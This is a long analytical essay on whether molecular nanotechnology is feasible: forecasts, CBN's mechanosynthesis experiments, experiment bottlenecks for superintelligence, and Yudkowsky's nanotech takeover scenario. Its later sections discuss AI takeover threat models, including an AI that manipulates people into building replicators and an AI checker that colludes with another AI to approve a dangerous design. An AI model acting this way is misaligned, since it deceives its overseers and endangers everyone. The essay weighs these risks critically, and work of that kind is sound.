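In 2007 Foresight and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that helps run several US national laboratories, published *Productive Nanosystems: A Technology Roadmap*. Drexler was a main contributor. The roadmap covered both scanning probes and self-assembled structures made from molecules such as DNA and protein. Its contributors largely took the goal of atomically precise manufacturing for granted and considered how to reach it. The roadmap shows that researchers outside Drexler's immediate circle were willing to plan for the technology, but it did not independently test whether the technology is feasible.

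Open Philanthropy's review was independent of the nanotechnology industry, but not of Drexler. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. He interviewed Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the bioengineer Adam Marblestone, who was a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. The review was quick, and Beckstead did not try to judge the technical arguments himself.

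The interviewees generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was plausible in principle. Their agreement is some evidence that it is, because Jones and Moriarty were among the best-informed critics. But "some form" is broad, and Beckstead admitted that he had only an incomplete idea of which materials, speeds and products each person had in mind. None of the five suggested that the Drexler–Smalley exchange had settled the question.

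They disagreed more about why progress was slow. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible and which route to take. Jones thought the science was hard, although he accepted that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting funding. Both explanations could be true, and funding was small. The GiveWell copy of the review lists the Foresight Institute's 2013 revenue as $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing's as $2,194. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's 2015 budget was more than $1.5 billion, none of it for a focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing.

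### Dated predictions

The forecasts below concern roughly the same technology, though the forecasters defined it differently. titotal quotes a 1999 text in which Yudkowsky gave his own guess and reported Drexler's, so Drexler's date is second-hand. The forecasts include one from Mihail Roco, a chief architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, because Drexler's supporters were not the only optimists.

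| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (reported by Yudkowsky) | 1995 | Around 2015 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 | Failed |
| Smalley | 2001 | Never | Undecided |
| Kurzweil | 2003 | "Full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s | Undecided, but looks very unlikely |
| Roco | 2006 | Benefits such as nanorobotic systems in 10 to 30 years | Undecided until 2036 |
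| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | With ideal funding, massively parallel assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030 | 2023 stage missed, 2030 looks very unlikely; the funding never came |
| Drexler and Phoenix | 2014–15 | Possible within a decade, given large investment and an agreed route | Untested, because neither condition held |
| titotal | 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever | Undecided until 2083 |

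The only two unconditional dates that have passed were both too early. They are not independent, because Yudkowsky started from Drexler's date and assumed that progress had sped up. They are good evidence that enthusiasts in the 1990s badly underestimated the work involved, but much weaker evidence that the machines are impossible, since such a forecast can also fail because nobody pays for the research or because the route is longer than expected.

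A lack of money partly explains why the Nanofactory Collaboration missed its schedule. Its ideal budget was $1 million to $5 million a year. It valued participants' contributions of time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The ten-year total of $3.8 million was less than the top of the budget range for a single year. But Moriarty's group was properly funded, and practical problems still stopped its work on diamond within a year, so the collaboration would probably have missed its schedule even with the full budget.

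Kurzweil correctly predicted that most electronic technology would have features smaller than 100 nanometres by the 2020s. He also guessed that this trend would lead to molecular assembly, but smaller transistors did not bring it any closer, because chipmakers carve patterns into a surface without choosing where each atom goes.

The National Research Council made a similar extrapolation more cautiously. If the smallest features that factories could make kept halving in size every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Eight halvings would shrink them from 90 nanometres in 2006 to 0.35 nanometres. Four halvings should have happened by now, giving lines less than 6 nanometres wide, but the narrowest wires on current chips are roughly twice that width.

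Smalley's prediction that an assembler would never be built is hard to score, because only a working assembler could prove it wrong. Each year without one supports his prediction slightly, but it supports a forecast that one will be built in 2083 just as well. His specific arguments about fingers were easier to test, and they failed. Moriarty's narrower doubts have held up better. In 2005 he was understood to doubt that anyone would repeat a simple two-reaction cycle several times within five years, and nobody had done so with a dimer tool by 2010.

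### What the experiments have overtaken since 2023

titotal's 2023 essay is still one of the most careful sceptical accounts, but some of its description of the field is now out of date. titotal wrote that placing a single dimer on a surface had "turned out to be too hard". CBN has since done it many times on silicon, though nobody has yet done it on diamond. The imaging problem that titotal blamed for the failed diamond experiments also became less serious in 2024.

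Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That is still mostly true, because CBN has not built up a solid part. He also thought that routinely picking up an atom and then dropping it was much harder than sliding atoms around. CBN now picks up and drops atoms dependably, but with a different tool for each step.

titotal got one thing right that the optimists had missed. The essay suggested that the simulators might have produced something useful to experimenters if they had studied silicon as well as carbon. Silicon is the surface on which Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues at CBN eventually succeeded.

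The guess of at least 60 years depended on the rate of research in 2023, when titotal called diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". Within two years Freitas and Merkle had co-authored a paper on mechanosynthesis experiments, so the field had probably been more active than it looked from the published record. This also weakens a reassurance in Open Philanthropy's review. Its interviewees thought a close observer would be very unlikely to miss a sudden advance towards dangerous capabilities unless it came from a secret project. CBN's results are nowhere near dangerous, but a private company produced them, and anyone who followed only the journals would have had little warning.

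## How much experimentation the technology would need

Developing molecular nanotechnology would take ideas for tools and machines, computation to predict which of them should work, and experiments to find out whether they do. A very capable AI might supply the ideas and computation much faster than people can. How soon it could build a nanofactory would then depend largely on how many experiments the work required, how long each took, and how many could run at once. CBN's project provides the best available figures.

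### What CBN's project cost

The project began as a start-up called Nanofactory Corporation. Damian Allis joined in 2008, according to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Brian Wang, an early investor in the company, writes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that Jeremy Barton arrived in 2009 to build its experimental programme. Canadian Bank Note, an Ottawa company that prints money and passports, bought the start-up in 2017 by Allis's account, or in 2018 according to press reports. The buyer hoped to make security features that counterfeiters could not copy.

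In July 2019 the Canadian government promised C$40 million towards a C$220 million project at CBN Nano (Government of Canada, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). The company then had about 70 staff and expected to employ nearly 300 (Ottawa Business Journal, *Ottawa nano-tech firm lands $40M from feds to manufacture better bills*). The five-year plan included a new laboratory and 212 new researchers and technicians (Henderson, *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification with $220-million nanotechnology R&D*, 2019). The spending and hiring figures are plans, not a record of what the company did. Fifty-eight present or former employees signed the June 2026 paper on bare silicon, which suggests a research staff nearer 70 than 300.

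CBN's three papers report more than 700 trials, including 360 attempts on bare silicon and 351 carbon placements on prepared silicon. Even if each trial took an hour, one microscope could finish them all in about a month of continuous work. The company surely ran many more trials than it counted, but most of the seventeen years before the first paper must have gone into making such trials possible.

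The theory took far fewer resources than the experiments. Freitas and Merkle worked out the 65 reaction sequences in their *Minimal Toolset* in three years, and the computing would cost around $5,000 at five cents a processor-hour. CBN has demonstrated four main reactions, and if its staff stayed at about 70, it has put nearly 500 person-years into the project since 2019.

That comparison overstates the work each further reaction takes, because all four used the same microscopes, probes and preparation methods. CBN published all four within six months, although the company is secretive and may have held back earlier results.

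Drexler's supporters had long blamed slow progress on a lack of funds. Gordon McKechnie, a senior vice-president of Canadian Bank Note, agreed, telling Henderson that "no one has been prepared to throw the money at it." In July 2019, he expected to establish "within the next year or two" that atomically precise manufacturing was possible. The first paper appeared more than six years later. The company may have had its results well before it published them, so the delay is weak evidence that McKechnie was too optimistic. But the project shows that money mattered, since the Nanofactory Collaboration had a tiny fraction of the project's budget and never placed a dimer.

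### Where the time went

Barrera and colleagues list the problems they had to solve before they could build anything on a probe. They had to make clean probes reliably, check how the atoms at the end were arranged, align a molecule with a chosen atom, recognise what reaction had occurred, and bring several molecules to the same spot in turn. Moriarty had raised most of these problems in 2004 and 2005, so CBN's staff did not spend years identifying them, though overcoming them may have taken years.

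Much of the work involved materials and instruments. The company built its own microscope head and a holder that passes current through the probe chip so that the tip gets hottest. It also had to find a good heat treatment by experiment. Silicon probes heated to 1,100 degrees Celsius for 30 seconds still had bumps tens of nanometres high, but two minutes at 1,200 degrees left clean, flat terraces.

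Routine preparation is slow too. Etching a probe about 200 micrometres tall takes around three hours. A silicon sample has to bake at 650 degrees for several hours, then be heated further and left to cool for at least twenty minutes. The source of tool molecules needs at least half an hour to reach a steady temperature before technicians can deposit the molecules. Faster thinking would not shorten any of these steps, though a laboratory could prepare many samples at once.

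Better thinking might still have saved a lot of time. CBN's most important idea was to put the tools on the flat sample and build on the probe, which made several of Moriarty's problems much easier. The idea does not seem to depend on any discovery made after 2005, so a cleverer group might have had it sooner. The company also wasted time on early attempts to shape probes inside the microscope, and researchers were already cleaning flat silicon by heating it to 1,200 degrees. Someone who had connected those facts earlier could have skipped some of the failures, but would still have needed to test the new method.

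Calculations predicted some outcomes better than others. For carbon placement on bare silicon, Blue and colleagues calculated that the bond the tool had to break was only 0.03 electronvolts stronger than the one it had to leave intact, a difference too small to predict the outcome. For the redesigned tool that removes silicon, the calculated gap was ten times larger, and the tool behaved as they expected every time. Calculation can therefore replace many experiments only when one outcome has a clear advantage.

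CBN also needed experiments to interpret its other experiments. Oliver MacLean and colleagues made the same small carbon structures on silicon by a different method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene. According to Somewhereville, this gave the company an independent check on what its images showed. Simulated images were not enough by themselves, because how closely they matched the real ones depended partly on the choice of DFT approximation.

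None of the papers reports how much of the seventeen years went to thinking and how much to physical work. They suggest that instruments and surface preparation took much more effort than choosing reactions, and that one good idea about how to arrange the experiment removed several practical obstacles at once.

### The exchange between titotal and Kokotajlo

When titotal published the essay on diamondoid nanobots in September 2023, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) could develop atomically precise manufacturing in a few years. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not do so within a lifetime.

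Their estimates were closer on some points than the tone of the exchange suggests:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose diamondoid nanofactory that can copy itself is physically possible | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| A self-replicating system more impressive than existing life is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
| If such a machine is possible, a galaxy of superintelligences could build it in a million years | "Of course" | Almost certain |
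| A million superintelligences would build a very powerful nanofactory within a few years | About 50% | Probably not (no figure) |
| They would build it from diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

In the second row, Kokotajlo meant something dramatically more capable and programmable than ordinary organisms, while titotal meant anything that outperforms bacteria and viruses. Titotal had no idea how far beyond them engineers could go. Another commenter, Muireall, added that machines made of softer materials would need systems for repair and recycling, as cells do, so giving up diamondoid would not necessarily make the design easier.

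Kokotajlo's 50 per cent also depends on generous conditions, in which the superintelligences cooperate, have an obedient nation of people to work for them, and don't have to hide. He called the number a guess and accused titotal of guessing too. titotal doubted that so many AIs would cooperate, and was thinking mainly of an AI that had to work in secret.

Their main disagreement was about experiments. titotal argued that an AI relying on people in a laboratory would be limited to human speed. To replace them, it would need an automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. People would have to order parts, wait for deliveries, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and they would spend much of their time working out why the last experiment had failed.

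Kokotajlo answered that people could do physical work for the AIs without setting the pace of the whole project. He thought an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or at most a couple of years. He still considered experiment a possible constraint. He expected ideas to be plentiful, but was undecided whether laboratory data or computing power would run out first.

CBN's history gives each of them some support. A technician takes most of a day to prepare a sample, no matter who chose the recipe, so titotal is right that some work has a fixed speed. But some of the seventeen years were probably spent on methods that failed, and choosing better methods could have saved time even if every technician had worked at the usual pace.

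titotal's main example of an obstacle that theory misses was Moriarty's ten months on diamond. titotal wrote that theoreticians could easily overlook such a problem, and that it was almost impossible to predict for anyone who wasn't an expert in the field. An expert might therefore predict it. Everyone knew that diamond was harder than silicon, and Moriarty had warned about unreliable tips before he started. An AI that had absorbed what experimenters know could probably have foreseen much of the trouble. But foreseeing it would not have restored a blunt tip or prepared a better surface.

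Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that nobody knows how much research a nanofactory needs, even to the nearest factor of ten, so an estimate should cover a very wide range. Suppose it needs between one and 100 million times as many experiments as people have done so far, with each of the eight factors of ten in that range equally likely. If AIs could run 10,000 times as many experiments, they would cover four of the eight and have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. If they could run only 100 times as many, the chance would fall to 25 per cent.

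This is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the result depends entirely on the range and on how many experiments the AIs could run. A million superintelligences would have far more than a million times as many ideas as a small research group, but not necessarily a million times as many microscopes.

### Whether thinking can replace tests

Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident than Kokotajlo that physical tests would not delay a superintelligence for long. In the nanotechnology supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they describe the problem as mostly "a cognitive challenge" and do not expect the testing phase to be very long. They defend the general point in another supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

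They begin by conceding something. Suppose a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of a project consists of physical work that thinking cannot shorten, even infinitely fast thinking can speed up the project by at most

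1 / *f*

If such work took up half of CBN's seventeen years, no amount of intelligence could have brought the total below eight and a half years. If it took up a tenth, the total could have been under two years.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that good thinking would reduce *f* itself. A superintelligence could find the answer in existing data, invent a quicker test, or run many crude tests at once. It could combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. They also imagine a single bacterium engineered to make many candidate drugs, so that a laboratory has to fill only one order.

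They point out that engineers already work this way when tests are expensive. Software developers experiment constantly, while the builders of space probes think for years and pack as many instruments as possible into one launch. The Human Genome Project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using improved equipment, and finished two years early.

These are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to need fewer experiments than people do. The examples are weaker evidence for work with surfaces and tools that nobody has used before. Designers of space probes can plan so much in advance because other people have already tested the metals, fuels and electronics. The genome project sped up once its researchers had better machines, which engineers had to build and test. The bacterium would help with drugs and perhaps with protein machines, but it would be no use for experiments in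 a vacuum at 4 kelvin.

How much testing remains depends on where a project starts. One that starts with proteins could order thousands of designs at once from existing suppliers, whereas one that starts with scanning probes needs rare instruments. After fifteen years of scanning-probe work, Barton now leads an institute that draws on recent protein engineering to develop electronically controlled molecular machines, according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Jeremy Barton*. But nobody has shown how to get from protein machines to stiff ones, so the cheaper protein experiments may not lead to a nanofactory.

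### A thousand experiments

Suppose developing a nanofactory requires 1,000 more experiments. If each depends on the result of the one before, they take 2.7 years at one a day, or about six weeks at one an hour. A laboratory with 100 sets of equipment can finish sooner only if some of the experiments don't depend on each other. The table assumes that dependent experiments run one at a time and the others run in batches of 100.

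| Experiments that must run one at a time | Rounds needed | At one round a day | At one round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.7 years | 6 weeks |
| 500 | 505 | 1.4 years | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 109 | 3.6 months | 4.5 days |
| None | 10 | 10 days | 10 hours |

Working faster helps in every row, but extra equipment helps in the top row only if researchers run experiments before they know which ones they will need. Suppose every experiment has ten possible results, each calling for a different next experiment. To complete three steps in one round, and so save two rounds, a laboratory would have to run 111 experiments: the first, all ten versions of the second and all 100 versions of the third. Completing seven steps in one round would take more than a million experiments.

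Good predictions could greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. If theory correctly forecast nine results in ten, only about 100 of the 1,000 experiments would produce a surprise. Researchers could plan the others in advance and run many of them together, so the work might take little more than 100 rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that thinking can replace waiting in this way, but this works only where predictions are reliable. It would not have worked for CBN's carbon placement on bare silicon, where the result was close to a coin toss. It also fails when an experiment needs the physical product of the previous one, as when a builder adds a second layer to the first.

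Real experiments vary in length, but the calculation treats them all as equally long. If twenty of the thousand each required new equipment that took three months to build and test, and each design depended on the one before, those twenty alone would take five years. CBN's experience suggests that a few such long steps could matter more than the number of routine trials.

### What AI could do in 2025 and 2026

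AI can now run some of the routine trials. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves molecules across a copper surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope. One program finds the molecules in the image. Another learns by trial and error which voltage, current and speed will move a molecule to its target without damaging the microscope's tip. The system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern in 25 hours, using about 900 moves.

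At that pace, a machine could do 1,000 trials in little more than a day. The work was easier than mechanosynthesis, because the tip nudged whole molecules along a surface and did not have to make strong bonds. A person still had to step in occasionally to repair the tip, the kind of job that had slowed Moriarty on diamond. CBN's method might suit automation better, since the operator can move to a fresh tool molecule. Software might also be able to recognise a tool's state from its image, and Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to do this.

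Automated laboratories can make materials quickly but misjudge what they have made. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues argued the next year that none of the compounds was new, and that the mistake arose partly because the automated analysis had misread X-ray measurements. The robots' task, mixing and heating powders, was also much simpler than preparing a clean probe in a vacuum.

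Simulation has also become much faster. In 2023 titotal thought that faster software would give a mechanosynthesis project run that year only slightly more accurate results and a few extra papers. That part of titotal's essay is out of date, because neural networks trained on DFT results can now run about 10,000 times faster than DFT. Researchers could use them to screen many more tools and side reactions before starting laboratory work, although the extra speed does not help to predict the outcome when two bonds are as closely matched as those on bare silicon.

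At Oak Ridge, people chose the honeycomb pattern, and the AI learned how to move the molecules into it. The researchers hope that later systems will start from a desired electronic property and work out the structure themselves. That would still be a narrower task than coming up with CBN's idea of building on the probe, which changed the design of the whole experiment.

These systems are therefore good evidence that AI can speed up routine trials and calculations, but poor evidence about how quickly it could come up with new ideas. They are even weaker evidence about the superintelligences in Kokotajlo's question, which would by definition be better at research than people.

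Researchers could make the estimate less of a guess. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends choosing one technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they control, and estimating how long they would need. For a nanofactory, that requires listing the experiments and how they depend on one another. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first comprehensive account of an experimental path to a nanofactory dates from 2025, two years after titotal and Kokotajlo gave their estimates.

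## Nanotechnology in arguments about AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the scenario that titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed about, in which a superintelligence uses molecular machines to kill everyone. People feared such machines long before anyone worried that an AI would build them.

### From grey goo to AI

Freitas and Merkle think the physicist Freeman Dyson may have been one of the first scientists to warn of the danger. In a 1972 lecture, he predicted that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century. Drexler made the warning famous in *Engines of Creation*, where he wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, and that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." He also named thinking machines as a threat to life on Earth, but most of the argument that followed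 was about grey goo, runaway replication that people imagined starting with an accident in a human laboratory.

In a 2000 essay, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed that researchers give up nanotechnology and some other emerging technologies. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) credits the essay with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, ETC, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how fast replicators could consume the living world. He thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on earlier versions.

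By 2013, LessWrong writers used molecular nanotechnology as an example so often that a contributor who worked on materials wrote *For FAI* (FAI stands for friendly AI) to complain about it. Yudkowsky kept using it. His *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, describes an AI with internet access that gets unwitting people to make a first generation of protein machines. These build a second generation from stiffer materials. The second-generation machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at about the same moment.

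Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology in the list as a measure of ability. He counts an AI as dangerous once it is smart enough to build such a system, because people could not learn from a mistake that killed them all. He thinks people would need an AI about that powerful to stop anyone else from building a lethal one. His deliberately excessive example is an AI that uses nanomachines to destroy the world's AI chips. If he is right, people can't stay safe by using only weak AIs.

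### The five premises

The argument behind the scenario is roughly this:

1. Physical law permits self-replicating molecular machines that could overwhelm humanity.
2. A superintelligence could design them with little experiment.
3. It could get them made.
4. Nobody would notice in time.
5. Any defences would fail.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone could do so. Yudkowsky argues on other grounds that it would want to.

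Living cells show that molecular replicators are possible, but the scenario needs replicators that beat living ones in the open. One reader of *For FAI* quoted a physics professor as saying that grey goo already exists and "it's called bacteria," but bacteria have not consumed the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that evolution never came close to the physical limits, which is probably true. Freitas and Merkle list five capabilities that grey goo would need: moving around, protecting its interior, carrying its own controls, digesting whatever it found and building copies of itself. CBN's experiments, the best experimental evidence, concern a different kind of machine. They bear only on building, and they were done in a vacuum with operators supplying everything else.

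Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2004 that manufacturing needs no free-roaming replicators, so runaway ones would exist only if someone set out to build them. A fixed factory that depends on prepared ingredients and outside power cannot replicate out of control. This is a strong reason not to fear an accident, but it does little to address Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI builds replicators on purpose. An AI in control of ordinary nanofactories might not even need replicators, since it could use the factories to make large numbers of conventional weapons.

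CBN's long struggle with tips and surfaces is the best evidence against the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that better thinking would replace most of the tests. Yudkowsky adds that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding, and that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2. That is a fair point, but AlphaFold 2 was trained on well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and nobody has a comparable collection of measurements on diamondoid machines. Yudkowsky also says that training an AI on a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive, and concludes that an AI able to build it must have abilities that extend far beyond its training. The first machines would therefore also depend on untested predictions.

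To build the machines, an AI could order proteins from existing companies, but the step from protein machines to stiff ones is still missing. It would struggle to arrange scanning-probe work secretly over the internet. However, it might not need secrecy, since Yudkowsky's list of cases includes an AI that people have "explicitly authorized to build a nanosystem". Companies and governments would have strong reasons to authorise this, given what a nanofactory could produce. The AI would then have laboratories and staff, and safety would depend on whether the people in charge understood what they were building.

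### How much warning people would have

Freitas's study from 2000 is the main attempt to put numbers on the fourth premise. He considered machines that turn the living matter on the Earth's surface into copies of themselves. Building them would release heat, which he took to be about 100 million joules per kilogram. For some 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms of living matter, that comes to

5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kg × 10<sup>8</sup> J/kg = 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> J

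The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by growing warmer and radiating more. If it warms by 4 degrees, it radiates about 10<sup>16</sup> watts more, and at that rate it needs 5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 19 months (Freitas rounds this to 20), to lose the heat. He chose 4 degrees as roughly the warming that climate scientists would notice at once. Faster machines would heat the planet more and be detected sooner, while slower ones would take years, giving people time to find them by sampling soil, sea and air.

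This limit is only partly reassuring. The time is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, so machines that released a tenth as much could consume the whole biosphere in two months instead of 20. Freitas also calculated that airborne replicators would leave far less warning, perhaps only hours after instruments could first detect them. Machines meant only to kill people would need much less material and would release much less heat than machines that consumed the whole biosphere.

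Freitas still concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every case he examined early enough. But he was recommending this monitoring, which included continuous infrared surveillance from satellites, so his conclusion holds only if governments set it up beforehand. His conclusion also covers only machines that have already begun to spread. People might not notice the earlier development work, as CBN's years of unpublished research suggest.

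In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Freitas's figures for airborne machines are neither an upper nor a lower limit on speed. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler had assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. This was cautious for his purpose, because it made it harder to show that a machine could work. Freitas then used the assumption to calculate the fastest possible spread, where it was no longer cautious, because it gave his replicators heavy shielding that slowed their copying. An estimate from *Nanosystems* that is cautious about what engineers can build may therefore understate the danger when used in a risk assessment.

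Their own range is much less convincing. They suggest that the shortest possible time to consume the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but "almost surely not three years." By Freitas's heat calculation, machines that finished in three hours would heat the planet's surface to the boiling point of water unless they released no more than about a hundredth of the heat per kilogram that he assumed.

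### Whether defences would fail

Freitas argued that defenders have three advantages: they can prepare in advance, they can fight without having to copy themselves at the same time, and disabling a complicated machine usually takes less effort than building one. Joy objected that a worldwide shield of defensive machines would itself be too dangerous to deploy. Freitas and Merkle answered that giving up the research would mainly hold back the responsible groups who would develop defences.

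Both sides of that exchange were thinking about human attackers, and Freitas assumed that attackers and defenders would have equally good technology. In Yudkowsky's scenario, only the AI has molecular machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of a few months could let the AI defeat all its competitors, human or artificial.

Yudkowsky doubts that other AIs of similar ability would protect people, because he expects such AIs to bargain with one another at humanity's expense. In one of his examples, an AI assigned to check another AI's nanosystem designs approves a dangerous design in return for a share of the gains. His prediction can't be tested now, because no AIs that capable exist. If several capable AIs did remain loyal to people, or if the leading AI were only slightly ahead, the fifth premise would be much harder to defend.

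### The lower-bound defence

Defenders of the scenario answer all these objections by arguing that if a human can think of one way to defeat humanity, something much smarter could use that way or find a better one, so showing that diamondoid replicators won't work would not make anyone safe. Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well.

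But the scenario sets a lower bound only if the plan would work. If the machines are impossible, or would take decades to develop even with a superintelligence in charge, the scenario's defenders have only the general expectation that a much more intelligent opponent would find some other way to win. That expectation is reasonable, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a good chess program without predicting any of its moves. But the beginner knows that the program has won thousands of games under the same rules, and there is no such record for a superintelligence acting in the physical world.

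In 2013, *For FAI* accepted that an AI smarter than people could take control by manipulating them and outplanning their institutions, but argued that adding nanotechnology only made the argument less credible. A commenter replied that nanotechnology was one example among a dozen. If so, writers lose little by leaving it out. A later summary of Yudkowsky's case, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, starts from the power of general intelligence instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote the takeover story in their 2025 book without assuming that the AI can do general-purpose atomically precise manufacturing. They discuss nanotechnology only in the supplement, where they say their guess about it "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book." They still think a superintelligence would most likely develop something at least as powerful.

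How much a refutation should reassure anyone depends on which premise it removes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI could get a weapon made without people noticing or stopping it. Suppose also that there are three candidate technologies, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. The chance that the AI has at least one usable plan is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 0.44

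If molecular machines were proved impossible, two technologies would remain, and the chance would fall only to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.38. It should fall a little further if Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology as the clearest case, since the failure of the best example counts against the others. But if it were proved that people would always notice such a project in time, the chance would fall to zero, whatever the technology. The lower-bound defence is therefore strong against objections to the chemistry, such as Smalley's, but weak against objections about manufacture, detection and defence, because most other plans would face the same obstacles.

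### The complaint about testability

An argument that survives the refutation of any particular example is hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, since they wrote the essay for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and open it by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

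They object to the book's theory that AIs trained by present methods will have alien motives, and their argument is not about nanotechnology. They argue that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They also reject the claim that people will get only one try, because they expect a long middle stage in which developers can find and fix problems. AIs at that stage would be powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not to take over the world. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which cannot conquer the world.

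The complaint applies at least as well to the lower-bound defence, because a critic can examine diamondoid replicators but not "some technology at least as powerful". Yudkowsky explains the missing evidence by saying that some dangers would not appear until an AI could really defeat its makers. He could be right, since a claim can be correct even if it is impossible to test in advance. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay also objects to counting only empirical evidence. But Yudkowsky is very confident about what the decisive evidence would show, and nobody should be if that evidence cannot arrive in time.

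Parts of the argument do lead to predictions about weaker AIs. If greater intelligence lets an AI find methods that people overlook, then AIs well short of superintelligence should sometimes find them too, even on problems that experts have studied closely. An AI found such a method in July 2026.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical way to prove who sent a message. An international team that included Leiden researchers designed it to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of a selection process run by NIST, the US standards agency. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found a serious attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic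 weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the result on 28 July.

Forging a signature requires solving a problem about a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The standard method works on the lattice in blocks, and the number of steps grows exponentially with block size. HAWK's designers confirmed that the new attack roughly halves the necessary block size (The Hacker News, 2026). If an attack used to take 2<sup>128</sup> steps, halving the exponent reduces it to 2<sup>64</sup>, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The designers withdrew HAWK from the selection process the day after Anthropic's announcement.

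This supports Yudkowsky on an important point, because qualified people had looked for weaknesses for two years and missed this one. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) emphasises that the model worked mostly autonomously. An evaluator who had relied on the experts' record would have underestimated what the model could do.

The comparison gives much less support to the claim that an AI could quickly build new machinery. Finding the attack took only thought and computation, and the model could test its ideas on the same computers, whereas a nanofactory's designer would need physical trials. The attack also exploited a flaw in one design. An AI building a nanofactory would have to make thousands of parts work together, and a single overlooked problem could make the attempt fail.

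The model also does not succeed at every task. Anthropic published a second result at the same time, an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a weakened version, and the full cipher is still secure. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, called the two results "very different in quality".

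### What evaluators can rule out

Evaluators who want to know whether an AI could do something dangerous often have to rely on the fact that no expert has found a way. Suppose they begin by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a method exists, and that two years of expert effort would find it 80 per cent of the time if it did. If the experts find nothing, the chance that a method exists falls to

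(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent

If experts would find an existing method only 30 per cent of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance that it exists only to 41 per cent. One case like HAWK can't establish the right figure, but it is a reason to trust failed human searches less when an AI can also search. Humans have done little searching for ways to build molecular machines.

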